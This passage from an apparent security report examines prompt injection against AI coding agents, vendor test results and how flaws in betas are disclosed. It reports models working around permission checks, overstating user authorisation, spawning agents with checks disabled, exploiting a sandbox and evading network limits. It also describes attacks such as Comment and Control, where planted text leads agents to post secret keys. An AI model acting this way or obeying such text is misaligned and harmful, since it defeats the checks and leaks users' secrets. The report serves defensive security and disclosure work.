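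The product may also have changed between the tests, since Trajectory Labs used versions from mid-July. But the results would be compatible even if both tests had used the same version.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. This response is consistent with the warning in the preview announcement that the classifier might let some risky actions through. On this view, auto mode makes dangerous actions less frequent, and a successful attack is one of the expected misses. A security boundary, by contrast, is a limit that a vendor commits to enforcing, so any way around it counts as a flaw to fix.

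That distinction is reasonable, but users could easily have missed it. Before the change, Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison in an interview that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". A week before making auto mode the default, Anthropic reported that none of 720 attack attempts had succeeded. If the intended design allows an attacker's code to run, developers who open material from strangers need a further safeguard, such as a sandbox, and the vendor should say so wherever it advertises the low rate.

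Anthropic has since released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. According to the summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in September, it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the report, but is in one respect more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. Better scores would be reassuring about Rehberger's attacks only if the evaluations included similar attacks.

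### Much higher rates from an independent benchmark

Other researchers have published far higher rates for current agents. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, built a system in which a language model invents attacks and creates the files, web pages and services needed to run them. It mainly targets OpenClaw and similar assistants, which keep instruction files, memory and skills from one session to the next. The researchers made a benchmark from 330 of the generated cases and ran it on seven harnesses, including coding agents, with four frontier models. Most of the agent systems had attack success rates above 50%. The rest had lower rates but lost significant functionality.

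This benchmark separates two stages of an attack that a single-session test would miss. In some test cases, the agent starts with clean files, and the attack succeeds if hostile text from outside ends up in the agent's memory, instruction files or skills. In others, the hostile text is already there, and the attack succeeds if the agent later does something harmful because of it. A high attack success rate in the second group shows what an attacker could do after planting the text, but not how easily they could plant it.

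Neither the rate of more than 50% nor Anthropic's zero measures everyday risk. Li and colleagues designed their system to produce effective attacks and tried the cases on OpenClaw before accepting them, so the benchmark probably contains a larger share of working attacks than an agent would normally encounter. The benchmark and the Trajectory Labs test also cover different products and kinds of harm, so their rates can't be used to rank Claude Code against the agents in the benchmark.

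Their results also suggest that vendors could afford to test often. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, generated the attacks, more than 30% worked against OpenClaw, and each success cost less than ten US cents. At that price, either a vendor or an attacker could generate a thousand working attacks for under $100 and replace them with every new version of the product.

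## What do vendors test before release, and what do they publish?

Most results vendors publish are for the model, not the product that customers install. Anthropic's system cards are unusually detailed, and in September 2026 they showed that an improved attacker succeeded in most coding attempts against several Anthropic models. OpenAI and Google have published less, so it is harder to judge whether their agents are safer.

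### Why a model's score says little about the product

A developer tests a model by giving it tools and a task in a test environment and counting how often it follows planted instructions. To test a product, the tester installs the agent as a customer would, keeps the default settings and records what runs. Only the product test covers the approval prompts, allowlist, sandbox and everything the harness does automatically. For example, testers could not have found that the harness of IBM's Bob misread compound commands by testing only the models behind it.

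Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. VentureBeat reports that, days after the launch, PromptArmor found a way to steal users' confidential files with instructions hidden in a document. The attack worked with Claude Haiku, a small model, and with Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable. It sent the files out through Anthropic's own web address, which the sandbox allowed whichever model the customer chose.

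A product may also use several models at once. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that the small model Haiku 5.5 can do coding work for the larger Opus 5.5. If Haiku reads a hostile file, the product's safety at that point depends on Haiku's resistance to the attack. Haiku did worse than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark of fixed attacks, but most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through the screen, so the gap in coding may be small.

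Even testers can overlook a default setting. Gray Swan discovered that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used thinking (reasoning before answering), because Anthropic's API had begun to turn it on by default. In the corrected results Anthropic published in September, computer-use attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 3.57% of attempts without thinking and 0.18% with it.

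A product test can also show that a safeguard works when the model fails. *AI agent governance* (WorkOS, 2026) describes a test in which the company planted instructions in an issue and asked an agent to act on the issue. A separate rule barred all agents from marking issues as done, so the system would have refused that change even if the model had been completely fooled. WorkOS tried only a handful of attacks, on its own product, and acknowledges that such rules don't help when the attacker wants the same action as the user.

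### Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1

Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) is the generally available version of what was then Anthropic's most capable model. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports attack success rates for several settings, with and without added safeguards. Gray Swan's automated attacker supplied the attacks for coding and computer use. Anthropic built the browser test itself, using attacks developed against an older model, and ran it in Claude Cowork.

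| Setting | Attempts | Success without added safeguards | Success with them | Scenarios with any success, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 |
| Browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 |

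The coding and computer use tests added only the prompt injection probes as safeguards. The browser test used full auto mode, which has both the probes and the action classifier.

Gray Swan also ran its fixed attacks, now 1,804 across 37 scenarios. An attacker allowed 15 attempts had a 0.3% chance of success against Fable 5.1 in coding, 4.1% in computer use and 0.0% in other tool use. By this test, computer use is the weakest setting and coding is nearly safe, but the adaptive attacker produced the opposite ranking.

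The September results suggest that attacks on coding agents failed in the earlier cards because the attacker of the time wasn't good enough at coding. Those cards reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 0% of the time in coding and up to 78.6% of the time in computer use. A popular explanation, which WorkOS also gave in August, is that coding was safe because the agent could do little damage there, however thoroughly an attacker persuaded it. But a coding agent that can run any command can do a lot of damage.

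The figures for Opus 5 changed even more. When Anthropic released the model in July, it reported that 0.56% of coding attacks succeeded. Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, calling the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully", and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited a success rate of zero in 129 browser scenarios. Less than six weeks later, the stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of coding attempts, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. With the probes on, it succeeded in 18.21% of attempts, but still at least once in every scenario. On a different set of browser attacks, the success rate was 2.09% without safeguards and zero with auto mode.

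Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test, not a forecast of real attacks, because the attacker practised on the same 40 scenarios it was later tested on. This is a fair reason to be cautious about the size of the numbers. But Anthropic intends to make this attacker its main coding test from now on, presumably because the old one had stopped finding much.

### The older model behind the new one

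The coding results for Fable 5.1 largely reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable has a classifier meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks, and when the classifier flags a request, the system may send that request to Opus 4.8 instead. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response.

Every successful coding attack on Fable 5.1, by either attacker, came after a safeguard against misuse had handed the request to Opus 4.8. Against the stronger attacker, Fable answered 2,826 requests itself and followed the planted instructions in none of them. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, which implies that it followed the instructions in nearly nine out of ten of those. The safeguard therefore exposed users to a different danger, because Opus 4.8 was easier to trick. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers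 interact.

The zero for Fable itself is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier decided which requests reached Fable and may have diverted the most aggressive attacks. Still, the card shows why a test should include everything that happens to a customer's request. On the fixed benchmark, attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs through the older model and four of 5,471 through Fable. The fallback made no difference there, so a vendor that used only the fixed attacks would have missed the problem.

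Even this card's coding results don't cover the agent as customers use it, because they exclude the action classifier that is now part of Claude Code's default mode on several plans. Trajectory Labs' test included the classifier but used different attacks. The stronger attacker's success rate against Claude Code in its default settings would be more useful to a developer than any figure in the card.

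### Which instructions does Opus 5.5 follow more often?

Claude Opus 5.5 had good results on prompt injection, but Anthropic noted an exception for instructions inside text that the user pastes into a message. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the model as stronger against injections from web pages and tools, and weaker against those in text that staff paste in themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the same behaviour among the problems developers may encounter and advises them to mark pasted text in user messages.

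Developers often paste in text written by strangers, such as an error log or a forum answer. Malicious instructions in that text are still indirect prompt injection, even though the model receives them labeled as part of the user's message.

Two of Claude Code's safeguards may also miss malicious instructions in pasted text. Pasted text isn't a tool result, so the probes may never inspect it, and the action classifier might treat a pasted instruction as the user's permission. Finding out whether this happens requires testing the product, not just the model. Anthropic's recommended remedy is also a change to the software around the model.

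The safety summary in Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5 but does not mention this exception. A customer who relied on the announcement could easily have missed the problem.

Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the new card again covers prompt injection and early use. The card also has a section on whether the model tends to publish harmful content to public package registries. An agent with access to a developer's publishing keys could harm other people this way even without an attacker.

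### What other vendors publish

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, VentureBeat compared what three developers had disclosed about prompt injection. Anthropic gave attack success rates by setting and by number of attempts, with safeguards on and off. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2's scores on prompt injection benchmarks but didn't separate the settings or show the effect of repeated attempts. Google wrote that Gemini 3 had "increased resistance to prompt injections" and compared it with earlier models, but didn't give absolute rates by setting. A customer can't work out the remaining risk from a relative improvement, since attacks that succeed half as often as before might still succeed 40% of the time.

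OpenAI had also reported more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers for the original GPT-5, but those figures measure effort rather than how often attacks succeeded. The security company Promptfoo later tested GPT-5.2 independently and found that attempts to get past its refusals succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% over longer conversations. Those attacks came from the user, so the results don't measure resistance to planted text, but they show how much a baseline figure can understate the success of attacks over longer conversations.

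The difference in detail persisted with a later model. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's, though he was judging the whole document, not its prompt injection results.

Anthropic's September card gives some absolute figures for rival models. The chance that one of Gray Swan's fixed attacks succeeded within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and between 24% and 53% for most other developers' models. Gray Swan tested the rivals as they are available to the public, and it isn't clear which safeguards they had. Anthropic also chose to publish the comparison. But the gap is large, and Anthropic's models ran without their dedicated protections against prompt injection.

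| Vendor | Test | Product or model | Tester | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Injection in four settings | Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks; Claude Cowork for browsing | Anthropic and Gray Swan | Success rates, with and without safeguards |
| Anthropic | Injection with auto mode on | Claude Code | Trajectory Labs | Yes: 0 of 720 attempts |
| OpenAI | Prompt injection benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Scores, not separated by setting |
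| Google | Injection resistance against earlier models | Gemini 3 | Google, with outside red-teaming of the model | Relative improvements only |
| GitHub | Safeguards in the harness | Copilot, running a Chinese model | Zhu and colleagues, independently | Yes, but not from GitHub |
| IBM | Red-teaming | Unclear | Not stated | None in the launch announcement |

VentureBeat's comparison covers neither GitHub nor xAI, the developer of Grok. GitHub's Copilot can run on models from several developers, so a model card for any one of them can't describe Copilot's approval prompts or defaults. Similarly, OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.2 can't replace a test of Codex. A customer choosing between coding agents would need each vendor's results for the agent itself, along with the model and settings used.

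### Staff use, invited testers, pilots and bounties

Laboratory tests cover only the attacks and tasks that their designers thought to include. Vendors also let people use the product before release, which exposes it to real projects and unexpected combinations of tools.

A vendor's own staff are usually the first to use a new model. Anthropic monitors its employees' use, and reports in the Fable 5.1 card that the model worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started further agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. No attacker was involved, but an agent that disables permission checks to finish a user's task might also do so to finish a task described in planted text. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the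 model occasionally tried to get around network restrictions.

Staff use is valuable because few laboratory tests would have produced such behaviour on purpose. Its weakness is that employees mostly work on their own company's code, where attackers have planted nothing. Thousands of IBM's developers were using Bob before outsiders found that its approval prompt could hide a command. Developers who approved only harmless commands would have had no reason to notice the flaw.

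Vendors can invite outside testers to attack the product. During outside testing of Fable 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low-severity but acknowledged that this and other recent cases "were caught by external evaluators, not by these internal evaluations". The vendor still decides who tests and what they may test. Anthropic now requires outside evaluations of its models to run with its blocking classifiers on, which brings the tests closer to what customers use but makes it harder for outsiders to find out how the model behaves when a classifier fails.

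Vendors can also test an agent with ordinary users in a limited pilot. The best-documented example is a browser agent, Claude for Chrome, an extension that can click and type on web pages. Anthropic offered it to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. The announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, reports a red-teaming exercise with 123 test cases in 29 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added new safeguards and 11.2% afterwards. On a small set of attacks specific to browsers, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

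Anthropic published these figures at the start of the pilot, so they came from its own testers and not from the 1,000 users. From the figures, those users could see that roughly one in nine deliberate attacks might still work, which was a good reason to keep the group small. According to WorkOS, by November 2025 Anthropic had reduced the rate to 1% with Opus 4.5, against an adaptive attacker allowed 100 attempts in each environment, and still wrote that this "represents meaningful risk". The tests differed, so the fall from 11.2% to 1% doesn't measure the improvement precisely.

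A pilot with no detected attacks is weak evidence of safety, because few criminals will prepare an attack on 1,000 people when they could wait for the full release. The vendor also learns of a successful attack only if its monitoring catches it or a user complains, and a user may not notice a well-made attack because the agent still delivers the result she asked for.

Bug bounties and competitions address the lack of determined attackers by paying outsiders to find attacks. Anthropic's system cards from May and June 2026 each have a section on a live bug bounty across several settings. The July and September cards have no section under that heading, though the bounty may have continued.

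Gray Swan took its fixed attacks from public competitions and kept those that worked against many different models. Contestants tailor attacks to the models they are targeting, so a model targeted in a competition scores worse on the resulting benchmark than one that wasn't. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets. The benchmark therefore contains no attacks written specifically for Fable 5.1, whereas real attackers would write some.

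If a bounty pays only for breaches of limits the vendor has promised to enforce, people have little reason to submit attacks that the vendor already expects its defenses to miss. Rehberger's attacks on auto mode, which Anthropic described as working as designed, could be attacks of this kind. Bounty hunters also tend to stop after one convincing success, so a bounty can show that an attack exists but rarely how often it works.

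### Should vendors publish their failure rates?

Customers need failure rates to decide how to use an agent. A developer who learned that the stronger attacker still succeeded in 12.80% of attempts with the probes on would have good reason to open unfamiliar projects only in a sandbox. She couldn't decide that from the phrase "our most robust model", which Anthropic could truthfully use for Fable 5.1 on the fixed benchmark. Publishing failure rates also lets readers notice when results change. Because Anthropic had published figures for Opus 5 in July, readers could see in September how much those figures had depended on the attacker.

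Vendors have reasons to be cautious about what they publish. Readers can easily mistake a high rate in a stress test for the risk in everyday use, and Anthropic worries that they will do this with its own new results. Publishing the rates can also hurt a vendor's business. VentureBeat praised Anthropic for publishing its rates, but its article opened with the 78.6% figure for Opus 4.6 and had no comparable figure for Google or OpenAI. A hurried reader might have concluded that Anthropic's models were the easiest to attack, although the later benchmark suggested the opposite. A vendor that expects such coverage may prefer to publish a benchmark score that the press is unlikely to quote.

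Some details would also help attackers. Attackers can't learn how to write an attack from a success rate, but they can learn which part of a system to target from a breakdown. For example, Anthropic published the finding that successful coding attacks on Fable 5.1 came through the older model while the company was still working on the problem. That was probably right, because developers who chose Fable for its resistance needed to know that another model might be reading their files. A vendor can withhold the wording of the attacks without making the rates less informative, provided it describes the tasks, the attacker, the number of attempts and the settings.

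The commercial objection would be much weaker if all vendors reported the same kinds of figures. VentureBeat advises companies to ask each vendor for attack success rates by setting and over repeated attempts, and to treat a refusal to provide them as a risk in itself. For coding agents, companies should also ask which harness, version and default settings the figures apply to.

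## How are flaws found in betas and previews reported and fixed?

Researchers usually report a flaw in a beta as they would one in a finished product. They tell the vendor privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. Vendors vary much more in what they tell their customers. By April 2026, Anthropic, Google and GitHub had all patched a serious weakness in their coding agents without issuing an advisory, the public notice that describes a flaw and names the version that fixes it. It is also unclear whether a flaw in a beta can be listed in the CVE catalogue, the public list that gives each known software flaw its own number.

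### The usual steps

This process is called coordinated disclosure. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list its common elements, such as an embargo (an agreed period of secrecy) and a shared publication date, but don't require any particular version of it. A typical case has six steps.

1. Private report. The researcher sends the vendor a description of the flaw, the affected version and enough detail to reproduce it.
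2. Confirmation. The vendor's staff reproduce the flaw and decide whether it counts as a vulnerability. Many disagreements about coding agents begin here.
3. Fix. The vendor changes the software and releases a new version, which the researcher may test.
4. Advisory. The vendor tells its customers what was wrong, which versions are affected and what they should do.
5. CVE number. An organisation authorised to assign numbers, called a CVE Numbering Authority or CNA, adds the flaw to the catalogue. Many vendors are CNAs for their own products. Others can use an intermediary such as the bug bounty platform HackerOne, which assigns numbers at its customers' request, according to HackerOne's *CVE Requests*.
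6. Publication. The researcher publishes a technical account, either once the fix is out or when a deadline passes.

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign a CVE number to a flaw before there is a fix, and the CVE Program recommends that it not wait for one. Once the CNA has made the number public, it has 72 hours to publish the catalogue entry.

The third step can take several attempts. Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security found a flaw in the version of Claude Code that runs in GitHub's automated jobs, then two more, each after Anthropic had patched the previous one. Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned a CVE number, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. If Meged had published after the first patch without retesting it, customers would have thought they were safe,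 and attackers would have had a good idea where to look next.

### What is different about an unfinished product

A public advisory can be useful even when the vendor of a closed beta can warn each user directly. If the flaw survives into the released version, it also endangers customers who weren't in the beta and never got the warning. Even if it doesn't, a company that let ten developers try the beta may want to know whether to replace the keys that were on their machines.

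Unfinished products also change quickly. OpenAI's Codex is widely used, but its version number is still below 1.0, which by convention marks unfinished software. It went from version 0.146.0, which researchers were checking in mid-August 2026, to 0.171.0 in November. At that pace, a report can be out of date before the vendor reads it. The vendor may truthfully reply that the code no longer exists, and the researcher then has to find out whether the flaw is gone too. A rewrite can also remove a flaw by accident, and then nobody may think to warn people still running the old version.

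A vendor may admit people to a closed beta only if they agree not to discuss it. Such terms protect unannounced features, but they can also prevent a tester from warning others about a flaw. The CVE Program partly addresses this by requiring every CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) to offer a way to request a CVE number without terms that restrict assigning or publishing it. A vendor that is a CNA and doesn't offer this loses its right to decide first whether to assign a number, and the researcher can go to another CNA. The researcher is still bound by any contract with the vendor, so she could face a legal claim for publishing what she found.

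### Can a beta have a CVE number?

The current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, recommend against assigning numbers to flaws in products that "are not and were never publicly available", such as a tool that only the vendor's staff have used. This recommendation doesn't apply to a public preview, which anyone can install, and the rules make no exception for products labelled as unfinished.

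A closed beta falls between the two. IBM could reasonably have said that Bob wasn't public in January 2026. But the rule refers to the product, not the version, and Bob has since gone on general sale. Read literally, the rule now allows a CNA to assign a number to the January flaw even if only the beta ever had it. The number would be most useful if the flaw had also reached a public version.

Other provisions favour assigning numbers. A CNA may not refuse to assign one solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. It should disclose a flaw and give it a number if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if people outside the vendor need to act on it. If it can't decide after a serious effort, it should assign one. Most of these are recommendations, and a vendor can narrow its own responsibilities by listing the products it covers. If the vendor has left the product off that list,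 or if it refuses or doesn't reply within 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, a supervising body in the CVE Program must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, that body must direct another organisation to assign the number.

A flaw can therefore still get a CVE number if the vendor says nothing, but somebody has to pursue it. The effort can be worthwhile because many companies rely on software that checks what they have installed against the CVE catalogue, and that software doesn't alert them to flaws without a number.

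### Jules, Antigravity, Gemini CLI and Kiro

Researchers were finding flaws of this kind well before Bob. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, who later tested Claude Code's auto mode, published the Month of AI Bugs, a series of reports on a different product or flaw almost every day. Willison summarised them in *The Summer of Johann* as they appeared. The 12 August report described how planted text could lead GitHub Copilot's agent to turn on auto-approve in a settings file, after which it could run any command. That flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53773.

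The next two reports were about Jules, a Google coding agent that works in the background on Google's own servers. On 13 August, Rehberger showed that planted text could lead Jules to leak private data. On 14 August, he showed that an attacker could take remote control of it, helped by its unrestricted internet access. When a product runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can fix it for everyone at once, so a CVE number is less useful than it is for a program on a laptop, where customers have to replace the old version themselves. But customers still need to be told of the flaw, since an attacker may already have copied their keys.

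Google first offered Jules as a public beta. It launched Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, and Antigravity, a code editor, as public previews, as Amazon did with its editor Kiro. It is hard to tell when researchers reported the flaws described here in Jules, Antigravity and Kiro, and when the vendors fixed them.

Antigravity shows how confused the public record can be. Tech Jacks Solutions' April 2026 briefing, *Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities Across Six AI Developer Tool Platforms Enable Code Execution*, gives one CVE number and one severity score, 9.5 out of 10, for eight products, including Antigravity, Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Under the CVE Program's rules, products share a number if they share the faulty code, but these eight come from five companies. The number probably belongs to one of the products, so the briefing is poor evidence that Antigravity's flaw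 ever had its own number.

The evidence on Kiro comes from Cymulate, the security company that did the research. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, opening a project or interacting with AI-generated content could be enough to run an attacker's code without the user's approval. Cymulate found different forms of this flaw in Kiro, Gemini CLI, GitHub's Copilot CLI, Cursor's command-line program and the Codex desktop app. The flaw affected both products that began as previews and established ones.

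### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack that worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three agents work inside GitHub, where they review proposed changes, respond to issues or write code. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan found the attack with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

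Guan called the attack Comment and Control. An outsider puts instructions in the title of a proposed change, or in an issue or comment. The agent follows them, collects secret keys from the machine it is running on and posts them on GitHub, where the attacker can read them. Because the keys leave through a site the agent is supposed to use, the attacker needs no server, and blocking unfamiliar network addresses does little to stop the theft.

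GitHub had the most protection. According to Guan's account, which ThreatCluster reproduces, the company had added three safeguards around the model: it filtered the information available to the agent's programs, scanned the agent's output for secrets and restricted its network access. Guan got past all three. GitHub by default withholds a project's secrets from some jobs that outsiders can start, so the attack on Anthropic's tool worked only against projects that had been set up to make those secrets available.

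Techzine reported that Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool critical, at 9.4 out of 10. Anthropic paid a bounty of $100, Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. infosecge's *Comment and Control*, by the security architect Gigia Tsiklauri, contrasts the total, under $2,000, with the $5,000 to $50,000 that a critical flaw in these companies' other products would typically earn. Tsiklauri doesn't give a source for that range, but even without it, $100 is strikingly low for a flaw that Anthropic itself rated critical. Tsiklauri concludes that the bounty programmes haven't caught up with this type of flaw and that customers shouldn't assume a flaw is minor because the bounty was small. Low bounties also give researchers less reason to report flaws privately to the vendor.

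According to a VentureBeat article, *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, the three vendors had patched their products by late April but had issued no CVE numbers or advisories. Some projects pin such tools to one version and don't receive new ones automatically, so their maintainers needed to know that they had to update. The CVE Program now recommends assigning a number in such cases. Anthropic later assigned CVE-2026-54316 in response to Meged's work on a related product, but that doesn't show that it ever issued a number for Guan's attack.

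Tsiklauri also points out that Anthropic had warned users that its security review tool wasn't hardened against prompt injection. Anthropic still rated the flaw as critical. A vendor can evidently warn users about a weakness and still accept responsibility when someone exploits it.

### Plugin4Shell

Plugin4Shell, published in September, was a bug in four harnesses that attackers could exploit without misleading a model. Coding agents can install plugins, or bundles of add-ons, from online catalogues. To stop a plugin's author from changing it after review, a catalogue can pin it to one exact version, identified by a 40-character code. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), researchers at Air Security found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository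 could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version. The fix is a short check that the version received matches the one requested.

The attacker has to control the repository, for example by stealing its maintainer's account, which is harder than posting a comment on GitHub. But pinning is meant to protect users if a plugin's author turns hostile or loses control of the account. GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as safe from such changes.

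Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) gives Air Security's timeline. The researchers found the flaw in May and reported it to all four vendors in June. Anthropic confirmed its fix on 17 June, in a release dated 16 June. Google replied on 4 August that it was retiring Gemini CLI and wouldn't fix the flaw. Air Security verified OpenAI's fix on 12 August. When it published its findings on 17 September, Microsoft still had no fix for GitHub Copilot.

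The two vendors that fixed the flaw differed in how much they told users. OpenAI's release notes for Codex 0.146.0 include an item about verifying plugin versions. Anthropic's notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 list nine changes, on topics such as scrolling and dropped connections, but not the fix. A company that uses release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install that version quickly.

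By 18 September, no vendor had published an advisory and Plugin4Shell had no CVE number. Digital Matters checked again on 27 September and found no advisory, CVE number or sign of a fix to Copilot. In late October, *2 Shell 2 Furious*, a website that lists similarly named flaws, still showed no number for Plugin4Shell, though it showed numbers for most of the others. This is weak evidence, because the entry may be out of date. Gemini CLI remained in use for longer than Google's answer might suggest. Google moved the tool's consumer users to a successor in June, but Li could still test version 0.70.0 in November.

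Under the CVE Program's rules, the flaw seems to need four separate CVE numbers. When several products have a flaw because of how they use another program, and there is a safe way to use it, each faulty product should get its own number. Here, the safe way is to include the missing check. The rules also recommend numbers for discontinued products, whose users arguably need the warning most, so Gemini CLI should get one even though Google has decided to retire it. A tag would show that no fix will come.

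The table compares what is known about products that were in beta or preview, or began that way. It includes Codex because its version numbers are still below 1.0.

| Product | Release stage | Reported to vendor | Fixed | Vendor's response | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Bob, misread commands | Closed beta | Date unclear | Not announced | Had warned users about auto-approve | None in the bulletins IBM issued from May to August 2026 |
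| Google Jules, data theft and remote control | Began as a public beta | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Google Antigravity, code execution | Began as a public preview | Not established | Not established | Not established | Doubtful: one number listed for eight products |
| Amazon Kiro, code execution | Began as a public preview | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
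| Gemini CLI Action, Comment and Control | Add-on to a product that began as a preview | Before 15 April 2026 | By late April 2026 | Paid $1,337 | None by late April 2026 |
| Gemini CLI, Plugin4Shell | Began as a public preview | June 2026 | Never, according to Google | Retiring the product | None by 27 September 2026 |
| Codex, Plugin4Shell | Public, version below 1.0 | June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | Listed the change publicly | None by 27 September 2026 |

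### Did the user accept the risk?

Vendors reject some reports because, in their view, the user agreed to what happened. A coding agent is supposed to run code. When a developer marks a folder as trusted, she permits the agent to use the programs and settings inside it, much as she would by building the project herself. If vendors counted everything that could go wrong afterwards as a vulnerability, they could only fix these vulnerabilities by removing features that customers want.

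Anthropic took this position on two reports about Claude Code, according to Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability*. It closed both as "Informative", a label for reports that a vendor doesn't intend to treat as vulnerabilities. Anthropic compared the reported behaviour to a git feature that runs a helper program to supply login details. Phoenix Security accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion, because git's feature has had seven CVE entries since 2020 and git's developers added protections after each one. Both reports also have CVE numbers, so a flaw can be listed in the CVE catalogue even if the vendor doesn't accept it as a vulnerability.

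Researchers reply that users often can't tell what they are agreeing to. Red Hat (2026) makes this argument about Claude Code's plugins. A plugin can contain a skill that starts a command, which runs a script, which contacts an outside server. Each step runs with the user's full permissions, but in Red Hat's words, users "consented to an install". Without a pinned version, someone who reinstalls the plugin gets whatever code its author has put there since, which they couldn't have known about when they first consented.

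Meged tested each vendor's agent on that vendor's own repository, with the default settings. The attacks worked there too, so the vendors couldn't blame a customer for choosing unsafe settings. Meged describes a common pattern in which one part of a product marks something as safe and another part later relies on that decision to do more than it was meant to allow. A product can also treat a user's decision to trust a folder as permission to do more than the user meant to allow.

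The CVE Program draws a line that helps with many of these cases, although it wasn't written for coding agents in particular.

| Situation | How the rules treat it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A default setting has surprising effects or lets an attacker in directly | Should count as a vulnerability | Meged's attacks on default settings |
| The user deliberately changed a setting whose risks are well documented | Should not count | Planted text leads to a harmful command while auto-approve is on |
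| A safeguard doesn't do what the vendor said it would | Counts if an attacker can use the failure to get past a security limit | Plugin4Shell; Bob's approval prompt |
| An attacker gets past a detector that everyone knows to be imperfect | Should not count, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or the vendor built it wrongly | An action classifier misses a harmful command |

The last row supports Anthropic's response to Rehberger, which described his attacks on auto mode as working as designed. But by then auto mode was the default for many customers, and the rules are stricter about defaults. A vendor can decide that a default isn't a vulnerability if its risks are consistently documented and widely known. Few users probably knew that a web page could still lead the agent to run an attacker's code.

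In the Copilot case from August 2025, the planted text switched on auto-approve before the harmful command ran, so the setting doesn't make the user responsible. The user also can't have accepted the risk in the Claude Code flaw that Manifold Security found, because the repository's command ran before she had answered the trust prompt.

Vendors have the better argument when the user agreed after a plain warning that a project's code might run, but researchers do when the prompt was inaccurate, came too late or covered only the first of several steps. Most of the flaws described here involve such prompts. A vendor could avoid many of these disputes by publishing, before the beta begins, the limits it commits to enforcing. Researchers would then know which reports the vendor will treat as vulnerabilities, and users would know which protections they shouldn't rely on.

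### Publishing before a fix, or waiting

The main reason to delay publishing a flaw until it is fixed is that publication helps attackers immediately, while users have no fix to install. But a vendor under no pressure may take its time, and an attacker may already know about the flaw. Researchers have usually compromised by setting a deadline. Since 2021, Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, has given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, plus another 30 for users to install the fix.

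On 13 November 2026, Project Zero announced that it was ending the extra 30 days. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explains that language models let attackers work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so withholding the details after the fix is released gives users a false sense of security. The models also make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw independently. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves it little time to negotiate over each one.

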